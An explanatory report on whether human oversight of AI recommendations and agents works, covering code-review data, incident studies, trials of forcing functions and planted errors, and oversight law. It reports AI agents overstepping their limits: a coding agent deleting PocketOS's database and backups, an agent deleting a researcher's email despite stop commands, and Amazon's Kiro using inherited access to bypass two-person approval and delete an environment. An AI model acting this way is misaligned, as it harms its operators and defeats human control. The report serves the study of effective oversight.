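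For every 100 pull requests before, there were 310 at the end, so the counts changed differently from the percentages. On that scale, the number with a written human comment rose from about 39 to 65, so reviewers as a group did more of this work. But the number that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold, from about 11 to 99.

He and colleagues describe the share of pull requests that were merged as essentially flat, although it fell from 91 to 85 per cent. The share of reverts, changes that undo an earlier change, also fell slightly. Both results are evidence against a sudden collapse in code quality, but they are weak evidence about the quality of review. The unmerged share is in effect an override rate, so it doesn't measure how many faults reviewers caught.

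People revert a change only after somebody notices a problem. The invented vendor's software might never prompt a revert, because nothing crashes when it skips a note. He and colleagues also found that authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, but this finding covers only the two weeks after the change. The researchers warn that all these measures miss defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain.

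When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review. The AI-labelled requests drew about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer from first review to merging. Human review seems to have fallen because of the volume of work rather than special trust in AI. The company was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on spending, so other companies may see smaller changes.

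*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for much of it. For "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the rate fell below 30 per cent. Their rate was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, so part of the difference predates agents.

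*On Autopilot?* (2026) gives more reason to worry about the outside maintainer's check. In its sample of open-source projects, contributors who did not own the code they were changing submitted 67.5 per cent of the AI-assisted pull requests. Projects approved these faster and with less scrutiny than AI-assisted changes from their own core members, whereas human-only changes from outsiders took longer. Most of the AI-assisted changes closed without an explicit review, although maintainers may have read some without recording it. In a 2026 UK test, however, an outside maintainer refused a harmful change that an agent had submitted.

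### Too late to stop

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 incidents from two public databases of AI failures into 12 overlapping types. They also divided the incidents by how autonomous the system was. In the 453 low-autonomy incidents, a person took part in each contribution the system made. In the other 242, the system took the lead, while people delegated the task, approved proposals or watched.

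Two of the types concern attempts to stop a system.

| Type of failure | All incidents | High autonomy | Low autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it in time | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| Someone tried to intervene or hand over to a human, but this did not restore control | 42 | 17 | 25 |

In all 60 incidents in the top row, nobody had a timely chance to intervene, and the system had high autonomy in 54 of them. In all 42 incidents in the bottom row, someone tried to intervene and failed, and the system had high autonomy in 17 of them. These counts don't show how often interventions fail, because the databases record failures, and a user who stops an agent in time rarely makes the news.

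In this collection, people had no chance to intervene in 22 per cent of the high-autonomy incidents and about 1 per cent of the others. Failed interventions were almost equally common in both groups, at 7 and 6 per cent. Wang and colleagues caution against inferring real-world frequency from such differences, partly because the high-autonomy incidents are mostly recent and journalists choose which failures to report. The low-autonomy group also includes chatbots that kept making sexual advances after users objected, which has little in common with a runaway coding agent.

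Two incidents show why an interruption can come too late. A coding agent deleted the main database of the company PocketOS, along with its backups, in about nine seconds. In another case, an AI safety researcher at Meta saw an agent deleting her email and had the authority to stop it, but the repeated instructions she sent from her phone did not work. She lost more than 200 messages before she reached her computer and shut the agent down.

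Approval rules can fail when an AI agent inherits a person's access. In December 2025, an engineer at Amazon's cloud-computing business asked the company's coding agent, Kiro, to fix a bug. Changes to live systems normally required approval from two people, but Kiro inherited the engineer's elevated access and bypassed the rule. It decided to delete and recreate the environment, and a service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours. Wang and colleagues note that Amazon tightened its review requirements only afterwards.

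Amazon reportedly requires a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes. A senior engineer may well spot a bad design that a junior colleague would miss. But the requirement protects a live service only if the agent cannot act without that approval, and it would not have helped in December if the agent never had to wait for approval. It also adds work for the people with the least time, and junior developers may check less if they know that somebody senior will look. One of Amazon's security engineers has criticised relying on people to approve one request after another.

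### Tired or out of practice

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this kind of supervision weakens the abilities it requires. A supervisor has to pay attention, follow what the agent is doing and know the work well enough to recognise a mistake. But agents produce plans, commands and code faster than she can read them, and their constant requests lead to what programmers call approval fatigue. Her skill also fades for lack of practice, as Bainbridge described in plant operators. Mitchell and colleagues add that careless approvals could also make later agents worse, because developers train models on human feedback.

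They argue that supervisors get tired and lose skill. The evidence for fatigue is better. In Anthropic's test with paid testers, people stopped about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Working developers could reach that point quickly, since Anthropic says the prompts require dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. Testers who saw more prompts may have differed in other ways, such as working faster, but a loss of attention is the simplest explanation. The test can't show a loss of professional skill, because that takes much longer than one session.

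Mitchell and colleagues' evidence on skill loss relies heavily on studies of people who used AI to do a task, rather than people who supervised an agent. One of these studies found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. That difference may reflect how much effort they put into the essay, and it doesn't show that a developer who reviews an agent's code gets worse at finding faults.

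In a more relevant study they cite, experienced developers overseeing coding agents treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Either shortcut would let the vendor's faulty rule through, since the plan need not mention notes without a time and the tests never included one. The first also makes the 39 per cent rejection rate for plans less reassuring, because checking a plan carefully offers little protection if the agent departs from it. But developers may take these shortcuts because they are busy, or may always have taken them, so taking them does not necessarily mean that they have lost any skill.

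Data from He and colleagues fit a shortage of time better than a loss of skill. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. She seems to have done as much careful reviewing as before and approved more of the rest without close review.

Whether a reviewer is tired or has lost the skill matters to an employer because the remedies differ. A tired reviewer should do better after a break or with fewer requests. One who has lost the skill would miss the fault even when rested and with only one change to review, and would need practice at writing and repairing code herself. The study by He and colleagues followed developers for 28 months but planted no faults. Anthropic's study planted a dangerous command but tested each person in only one session. Neither study can therefore show whether people become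 worse supervisors over the years.

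## Trials of measures to keep override effective

A reviewer who forms no judgement of her own, because she is tired or out of practice, can only follow the software's recommendation. One remedy is to require her to record a judgement before she sees the recommendation.

### Judging before seeing the advice

She has to look at the file to give an answer, and if the software's answer then differs from hers, she has a reason to look again. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, a device that interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think.

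*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such measures on 199 online participants. Each participant looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements. On a quarter of the questions it missed the main source of carbohydrate, so its advice was wrong. Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Under the three measures, others had to answer before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it.

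| Choosing which ingredient to remove | Advice shown at once | Three forcing designs combined | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose correctly over all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The forcing designs clearly reduced overreliance, but they recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice and left overall accuracy unchanged. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports that participants in the forcing designs also relied less on correct suggestions. They rated these designs as more complex. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more on the harder, two-part decision. When the AI was wrong, their fully correct answers rose from 2 to 11 per cent, while other people's rose from 3 to 6 per cent, a rise that could be due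 to chance.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues reported a much less encouraging result in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (November 2026). Their 48 participants, whom they call physicians although 18 were final-year medical students, each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's answer before listening. The other half answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, but set its accuracy to 90, 60, 50 and 0 per cent in four successive blocks of ten sounds.

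Participants' accuracy fell from about 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. In the last block the AI was wrong every time and there were only two possible answers, so accuracy was the same as the catch rate, the share of the AI's errors that participants rejected. The catch rate was 65 per cent for the group that saw the AI's answer first and 52 per cent, about chance, for the group that judged first.

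The difference of 12.5 percentage points is uncertain. With 24 people in each group, a 95 per cent confidence interval calculated from the published averages and standard deviations runs from about 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. The significant result that Schlicker and colleagues report is about how the gap between the groups changed over all four blocks. So the trial gives good reason to doubt that judging first helped in the last block, but much weaker reason to think it did harm.

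The judging-first group's initial answers did not get significantly worse as the AI deteriorated, so many participants must have given up a correct answer. Their confidence in their own judgement fell faster than their trust in the AI, which was defensible given what they had been told. Suppose a doctor's own classification is right 70 per cent of the time and she believes the AI is right 96 per cent of the time. When they disagree, she should think the AI has about a 91 per cent chance of being right. To rely on it less, she would need to notice that it had changed. Only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned a decline without prompting, though when the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed reduced reliability.

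Several differences between the trials could explain the conflicting results. Buçinca and colleagues pooled three designs, so the fall from 64 to 48 per cent does not estimate the effect of judging first alone, although they found no significant differences among the three. Their AI also made an error that people could see, since anyone who had noticed rice on the plate could check the AI's list of ingredients and find it missing. The heart-sound AI said only "normal" or "abnormal", so a doubtful listener had nothing to check. The meal participants also had no reason to believe a figure of 96 per cent. The visibility of the error seems the most important difference, but no trial has varied it alone.

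If that is right, judging first would not have helped the patient in the payment case. The reviewer would have read the therapy scores, written down day 17, and then found that the software agreed. Judging first helps people use the evidence they have, but the file did not mention the fall. It can also fail when professionals have a full file. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations in psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence.

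In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made diagnoses from pictures of ears before seeing an AI's answer. They disagreed with the AI in 499 of 1,300 assessments and switched to its answer in 79 per cent of those cases. Professors switched less often (66 per cent) than senior residents (84 per cent). Of the switches, 96 per cent ended in a correct diagnosis, so the high switching rate doesn't by itself show undue deference. Over all the assessments, clinicians corrected 384 of their initial errors after seeing the AI's answer and abandoned 46 correct diagnoses. A hospital that recorded only final diagnoses could not have calculated these figures. An insurer could likewise use recorded first judgements to learn which reviewers know something the software doesn't, even if recording them changed no decisions.

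The AI must not have access to the person's answer either. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 clinicians worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4. Clinicians scored 85 per cent when the AI went first and 82 per cent when they did, compared with 75 per cent without AI. The difference between the first two scores could be chance. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list 48 per cent of the time when the clinician had gone first, and 3 per cent when the AI had. The AI seems to have repeated what the clinician told it, in which case its agreement does not independently confirm the clinician's diagnoses.

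Judging first took about a minute longer per case in that trial (688 seconds against 631), but the difference was not statistically significant. When Everett and colleagues excluded the six clinicians who had not followed the instructions, the difference rose to about a minute and a half and was significant. An extra minute per case would add 40 minutes a day for a reviewer with forty cases.

### When explanations help

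An explanation can show a reviewer where a recommendation is wrong, but it can also give her a reason to accept the recommendation. In several recent trials, the effect on acceptance was at least as strong.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned above a certain income. All saw an AI prediction, and most also saw a written explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and did not make their decisions significantly more accurate. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. People overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and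 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The overall gain came from people agreeing more often with a system that was usually right, not from getting better at telling when it was wrong.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that the effect depended on the task. In one study, 27 people worked out the missing panels of visual patterns. Their accuracy rose from 37 to 50 per cent when they saw the AI's answer and stayed at 49 per cent when they saw its explanation. Their confidence rose only when they saw the explanation.

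The same researchers then used verbal logic questions from the LSAT, an American law school admission test, with an AI that was right 60 per cent of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who saw only its answer rejected it and found the right one 28 per cent of the time. People who also saw a written explanation from the AI did so 48 per cent of the time, and they accepted more of its correct answers. Overall, they were right 72.5 per cent of the time, more often than the AI itself. Each group had only 20 people, and the paper reports identical test statistics for accuracy and for recovery from wrong answers, so one of them may be a copying error. The difference in accuracy is large enough to take seriously, but the improvement in catching errors needs to be tested in a larger trial.

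In five experiments with 731 participants, summarised in *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task alone. A reader can check a written argument about a logic question line by line against the question, but checking a written account of a visual pattern may take as much work as solving the puzzle. People do not always check even when they can. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that links to sources can reduce overreliance, but that few people open them.

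Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposes a general rule that every consequential choice should come with the condition that would have changed it, in a form that somebody else can test. In the insurer's case, the software could state, "This date assumes that she has not fallen since day 8", and the reviewer would know what to ask the care home. An explanation such as "similar patients went home on day 17" would be persuasive, but nobody could check it. The software could also state a false condition, but a check could reveal the error. Lumbroso supports the proposal with illustrations rather than a controlled trial, and it would work only if the designers knew that falls mattered. A plain warning that the AI may be wrong, which three experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* examined, is easier to provide but does not show the reviewer where to look.

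### Training people to speak up

People who find an error may be afraid to mention it, so hospitals and airlines teach scripted challenges. In one common script, a nurse says that she is concerned, then that she is uncomfortable, and finally that this is a safety issue. Under the two-challenge rule, which medicine borrowed from aviation, a junior person who has raised a concern twice without an adequate answer takes stronger action, such as calling another doctor or, in a cockpit, taking the controls. A script should reduce *D*, how much a person stands to lose by contradicting a superior, because the superior expects the challenge and has heard the words before.

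Pian-Smith and colleagues (2009), in *Teaching residents the two-challenge rule*, gave anaesthesia trainees chances to challenge senior colleagues in a simulated operation, taught them the rule, and then ran another simulation. The trainees' challenges improved, but the study compared the same people before and after the lesson, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from knowing what the instructors wanted.

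Raemer and colleagues (2016), in *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, randomly assigned some of 71 practising anaesthetists to a 50-minute workshop on speaking up, then put all of them through simulated events in which a surgeon, a nurse or a fellow anaesthetist caused a problem. The workshop made no significant difference to what participants did in any of the three events. Participants said they had held back because they were uncertain about the problem, respected the other person's experience or expected repercussions. A script for speaking up addresses the expectation of repercussions better than the other two reasons.

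A good result in a simulator does not show what people will do at work months later. Salas and colleagues (2001), in *Team Training in the Skies*, reviewed 58 accounts of team training for flight crews, which covers speaking up among other skills. Crews generally liked the training, learned from it and changed their behaviour as intended, but the reviewers could not determine whether it made flying safer. Becker and Ayton found that the share of accidents with the captain flying rose after such training became mandatory, which is not encouraging, although many other things changed in those years.

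Training also cannot make a superior listen. The first officer on First Air flight 6560 challenged his captain repeatedly, and the aircraft still crashed. An insurer could strengthen the script by automatically suspending a decision after a reviewer's second objection until another doctor has looked at it. That would increase her effective authority as well as her courage, but it would also cause some needless delays. This sensibly extends the two-challenge rule, but the simulator studies did not test it in an office.

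### Planting errors in ordinary work

An organisation can test reviewers during ordinary work by planting wrong recommendations and counting how many they catch. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, argues that any executive who relies on human oversight should do this. His article is a commentary with no data of its own, but airports have used the method for many years.

Threat Image Projection software occasionally adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to an X-ray image of real luggage that a screener is examining. The software records whether she reports the threat and, within seconds, shows a message with the result and an explanation that the threat was fictional. She still has to check the bag for real threats.

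People miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in images resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people stay alert during long periods when targets were rare. The practice made people more willing to report a target, which normally also means more false alarms. It did not make them better at seeing targets.

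This supports the principle behind the airport system but does not directly show that screeners find more real bombs, which are so rare that an airport could hardly measure the difference. Records of projected threats are also a limited measure of individual screeners. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, recommended combining results over enough images to give a reliable figure and using a large, representative library of threats.

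Researchers have also used planted cases to measure detection in medicine. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30 per cent of these cancers. When six radiologists later viewed the same cases in a session where half of the images showed cancer, they missed 12 per cent. A test with frequent planted errors would therefore make reviewers look much better than they are, so rare ones give a more accurate catch rate. Frequent planted errors are still good for keeping people alert.

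Planted errors should be particularly useful for AI systems that are nearly always right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that a helpful track record made an AI adviser more persuasive, but not a human adviser. An occasional planted error, followed by feedback, interrupts that record before a real error does.

An organisation can plant errors in a chain and follow each one from one stage to the next. For example, an insurer might plant 60 wrong recommendations in a three-stage chain.

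| Stage | Planted errors arriving | Caught | Catch rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 60 | 42 | 70% | 58–80% |
| Two | 18 | 6 | 33% | 16–56% |
| Three | 12 | 1 | 8% | 1–35% |

Eleven of the 60 errors, or 18 per cent, get through. Three independent checks that each caught 70 per cent would let through 2.7 per cent, or one or two errors. The confidence interval for the whole chain runs from about 11 to 30 per cent, so chance is very unlikely to explain the shortfall. The shortfall could still be twice as serious in a bad year as in a good one, and the insurer would need about 230 planted errors to estimate the rate to within 5 percentage points. The uncertainty is greater if a few reviewers handled most of the errors or if many of the errors were alike.

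The low catch rate at stage three may have causes other than carelessness. Stage one catches the easy errors, so the 12 that reach stage three may be the hardest of the 60, or their files may all lack the same crucial fact. To find out, the insurer could introduce new errors directly at stage three, with the usual two approvals attached. If reviewers caught most of them, the low rate in the table would reflect how hard the leftover errors were. If they caught few, the insurer could remove the approvals from another random batch. A large improvement would point to deference to the earlier approvals, while no improvement would suggest a lack of time, skill or information. The insurer should also include sound recommendations that look suspicious, because a stage could catch every planted error by rejecting everything.

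Planted cases must never put a real patient at risk. The safest method is to copy a closed case, change the identifying details, and give the copy a wrong recommendation. Somebody outside the chain keeps a list of the planted cases, and the payment system blocks any action on them, even if all three stages approve it. The insurer should test this block on a few cases before relying on it. It should also delete the planted cases from its medical and financial records, and from any data it uses to train the software. A planted case could lead care home staff to prepare a discharge, so the test should stop before the case reaches the home unless the home has agreed to take part.

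Staff should know that the insurer plants errors, but not when. If managers punish reviewers for one or two misses, reviewers will look for the tests, perhaps by checking for odd file numbers, and reject sound recommendations to be safe. The tests also take time. At ten minutes each, 60 cases would take ten hours at the first stage, plus any time spent on them at later stages.

### Separate information and hidden approvals

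The remaining measures have less direct evidence behind them. Each addresses a different failure, so an organisation should know why its checks fail before choosing a measure.

Giving an approver information from a separate source addresses common-cause failure. The best field evidence comes from the Allegheny County hotline, where workers had heard the caller's account as well as seen the score. That study did not randomly assign which workers had a separate source, so it supports the measure but does not estimate its effect. In the insurer's case, the care home could send a short message on the day of the decision, reporting whether the patient has fallen, become confused or developed an infection. The message should appear on the director's page itself, since people seldom follow links.

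A second database that copies its entries from the first is not an independent source, and it would have listed the school at Minab as a military site too. Getting independent information also takes money and time, and it may require the insurer to see more of a patient's private records. The insurer could limit these burdens by asking only about facts that would change the decision.

Hiding earlier approvals addresses deference and information cascades. If the director sees the patient's file without "criteria met" and records a decision before learning the reviewer's, his decision adds independent evidence. He may still check less because he knows that a nurse has already looked. Hiding an earlier opinion can also remove useful information. For example, the student pilots in the French experiment made safer decisions in the most dangerous situations after learning that the captain wanted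 to go around.

The director can have both benefits if the page shows the reviewer's decision and reasons after he has recorded his own. Lumbroso argues that people at every later stage have to take an approval on trust, whereas anyone with the necessary knowledge can examine a recorded reason. The director would learn much more from "Therapy scores support day 17; nursing notes not seen" than from "criteria met". He would have to do a second full review, however, and if he did not have time for one, he would probably rely on the software instead.

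### Delay, stop and undo

Delaying an irreversible action can help when somebody is able to recognise a mistake but would otherwise learn of it too late. Suppose the insurer continues to pay for care for two days after it sends a notice. If 90 of every 100 recommendations are sound, the insurer pays for 180 unnecessary days of care. If care homes use the time to get six of the ten wrong recommendations reversed, the insurer pays for 30 unnecessary days for each unsafe discharge prevented. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an unsafe discharge does. If the homes get none reversed because nobody answers their calls, the delay prevents no unsafe discharges.

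The 30-second wait that Buçinca and colleagues tested delayed the AI's advice so that people would think, so it is not evidence for a notice period, which delays the action so that new information can arrive. Delaying an action can also be more dangerous than taking it. A crew that paused for a second opinion on a collision warning would have no time to climb, and if a hospital waited before treating suspected sepsis, the patient could die. A notice period suits decisions such as ending a payment or deleting a database, where a short wait usually does little harm.

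A working stop gives people the causal power that Sterz and colleagues require, and it can be more limited than a full shutdown. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* describes several such interventions, using the example of a car that parks itself. The driver can pause it while children pass, take over the steering for a while, or make it turn further from an obstacle this time only. For decisions about individual cases, the equivalents are rejecting the result, changing it, or altering a threshold for that case. The insurer's reviewer could freeze one patient's end date without switching off the software for everyone else, so she would have less reason to hesitate.

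According to the same work, a person needs to see what the process is doing, which interventions are possible, and how to start, end or reverse one quickly. These are design principles, and no trial in the paper shows how many errors they would prevent. They are plausible, since the Meta researcher could not use her phone to stop an agent. A stop control should work without the agent having to read a message, and from wherever the supervisor is likely to be.

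Organisations can run a drill to test whether a supervisor can stop an agent in time. They can have the agent begin a destructive action on a harmless copy of a system, then measure how long it takes for the supervisor to notice and give the stop command and for the action to end. If deleting the copy takes nine seconds, as it did with the PocketOS database, and stopping the agent takes forty, a stop button will not protect the database. The organisation would need to require approval before the deletion or make it reversible.

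Undo helps when people discover an error after the action is complete. For a database, this means keeping a backup that the agent cannot delete, which PocketOS did not have, and regularly checking that staff can restore it. Backups take up storage, and restoring one loses the work done since it was made. Undo can also make earlier reviewers less careful if they assume that somebody can always reverse a mistake.

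## Laws and operating rules on who may override

Organisations can choose whether to adopt most of these measures, but laws and operating rules leave them less choice. Some rules require only that a person is present, some also require that the person has authority, and a few require evidence that a real review took place. The insurer in the payment case could satisfy the first two kinds of rule without catching any errors.

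### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. It divides responsibility for that oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

Article 14 is mostly about design. The provider must supply the system in a way that enables the people who oversee it to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, "remain aware" of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Oversight is meant especially for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists risk management, data governance, accuracy and cybersecurity among them.

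A provider could meet much of this with a clear manual, a readable display and a working stop button, even if nobody used the button. Awareness of automation bias is also a modest aim, since the crews in the NASA experiment who had learned about it still followed 43 per cent of the wrong instructions.

The European Commission's *Article 26* text requires deployers to ensure that overseers have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This comes closer to effective authority. A reviewer with ten minutes per case and no access to the nurse's notes arguably lacks support, whatever her job description. But the article doesn't specify how much time or information is enough, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an opinion article, criticises companies for assuming that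 an organisational chart proves oversight, when it can show only formal authority.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, for example software that matches faces in a crowd to a list of names. According to the European Commission's text of Article 14, a deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. If each person wrongly confirms 20 per cent of false matches and they judge independently, only 4 per cent get through both checks. If both look at the same blurred photograph, the figure could be close to 20 per cent. But the article doesn't require the second person to work from different evidence or without knowing the first person's answer.

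EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A border post with one officer on duty at night may have a good case for a waiver. But a false match in these settings can lead to an arrest or a deportation, so the waiver removes the second check where a mistake could do the most harm. The rest of Article 14 still applies.

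None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. The original dates come from the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

| High-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
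| AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The duties generally do not apply to a system already in use on the relevant date unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The amendment left the wording on competence and support unchanged, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows, and it directs the Commission to include Article 26 in its guidelines on applying the Act. Those guidelines could define "support" in terms of hours and caseloads.

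Even if the invented insurer operated in the EU, the Act might not cover its software. The high-risk list includes pricing and risk assessment in health insurance and decisions about public benefits, but a private insurer's prediction of when a patient can go home may be neither. The care home would be in an even weaker position because it neither developed the software nor uses it. Its manager, who knows about the fall, is therefore not among the people Article 14 protects against a confusing display or a missing stop button.

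### When a score is already a decision

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. When one company's software produces a score and another company acts on it, this raises the question of which company made the decision.

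The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) answered this question in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held and delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

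CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) took the three conditions of Article 22 in turn.

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the court read it broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's software calculated the score, and everyone agreed that this was profiling, a form of automated processing.
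3. It must affect the person significantly. The German court that referred the case had found that when a score was too low, banks refused the loan in almost all cases.

The court held that SCHUFA's score was itself an automated decision because the bank "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would not get the explanation she was entitled to. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it.

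The ruling moves part of the legal responsibility back along the chain. Boardman writes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the agency, not just the lender, must comply with Article 22. The agency may produce such a score only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. There must also be safeguards, including the right to have a human intervene and to contest the result. The agency as well as the bank may now need a person to do this, because bank staff can disregard the score but cannot correct it.

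The result depends heavily on how the customers behave. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how often banks refused loans. The court did not set a percentage. On the same reasoning, Poland's job-seeker profiles would probably have counted as decisions, since counsellors changed only 0.58 per cent of them. A very low override rate can therefore have legal consequences for the company that made the recommendation, even if that company never sees the rate.

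This test shows who has effective authority but not how well anyone reviews. A bank whose staff read every file and agree with nearly every score gets the same result as a bank whose staff read nothing. It is also unclear how much difference a person between the software and the decision-maker makes. If the insurer's software came under the GDPR, the vendor could argue that the process was not solely automated because a nurse had examined the prediction before the director saw it. A court that followed the reasoning in SCHUFA would probably ask how often the nurse departed from the date the software predicted.

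Later decisions have made the ruling more concrete. In one Austrian case, a phone company refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by another firm, Dun & Bradstreet. According to CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer was entitled to an explanation that would let them understand and challenge the decision. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* adds that the firm has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. It can keep the algorithm from the customer, but business secrecy does not stop it from giving information to an authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

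Regulators have also begun to enforce the rule. In September 2025, the Austrian data protection authority prohibited another credit agency, KSV1870, from calculating and passing on a complainant's score for use in automated decisions unless the complainant consented, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*. Hamburg's authority issued a decision on the same principles that year. The law firm Michalsons explains that the SCHUFA case went back to the German court, which had to decide whether a German law permitted the scoring. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that proposed amendments to the GDPR were still under negotiation, so the rule could change.

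### Medical directors in Arizona

An Arizona law covers almost exactly the position of the medical director in the payment case. The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), in force since July 2026, bars a health insurer from denying a claim or a prior authorisation on grounds of medical necessity until its medical director has individually reviewed the denial. The director must exercise "independent medical judgment" and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source".

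The Arizona Medical Association's *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026) presents the law as a ban on AI as the final decision-maker, but the law's text never mentions AI. An earlier version in the Arizona Legislature did, and would have barred insurers from using AI to deny claims on medical grounds. The enacted wording is weaker because an insurer can still let software recommend every denial. But it is also broader, because "any other source" includes a nurse. A director who signs because the page is marked "criteria met" therefore breaks the rule even if he doesn't know that software proposed the date.

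The word "solely" limits what the law can achieve. A director who reads the reviewer's entry and glances at one therapy score has arguably not relied solely on that entry. The law sets no minimum review time and doesn't say which records he must open. According to a summary by the Arizona Legislature (2025), state law already required the medical director to sign a written explanation when refusing prior authorisation. A written reason gives the patient something to contest, but it is weak evidence that the director thought about the case, because software can draft a convincing one.

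The law may also not cover many of the patients whose cases prompted the public debate. The medical association describes it as a protection in commercial insurance, but the lawsuit over nH Predict concerns Medicare plans. Federal law has already preempted several of the families' claims in that lawsuit.

### Commanders and the use of force

The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not require a person to approve each shot. A missile-defence system may have to fire before anyone could approve it, and a commander can exercise judgement beforehand by deciding where, when and against what the system may operate.

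The directive requires developers to test the weapon realistically, and its controls must give trained operators clear ways to switch functions on and off. The weapon should keep to the time and area that the commander intended. If it cannot, it should end the engagement or seek further instructions. Senior officials must also review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces field them. The directive therefore requires evidence about the weapon, but not similar evidence about the judgement behind an individual attack.

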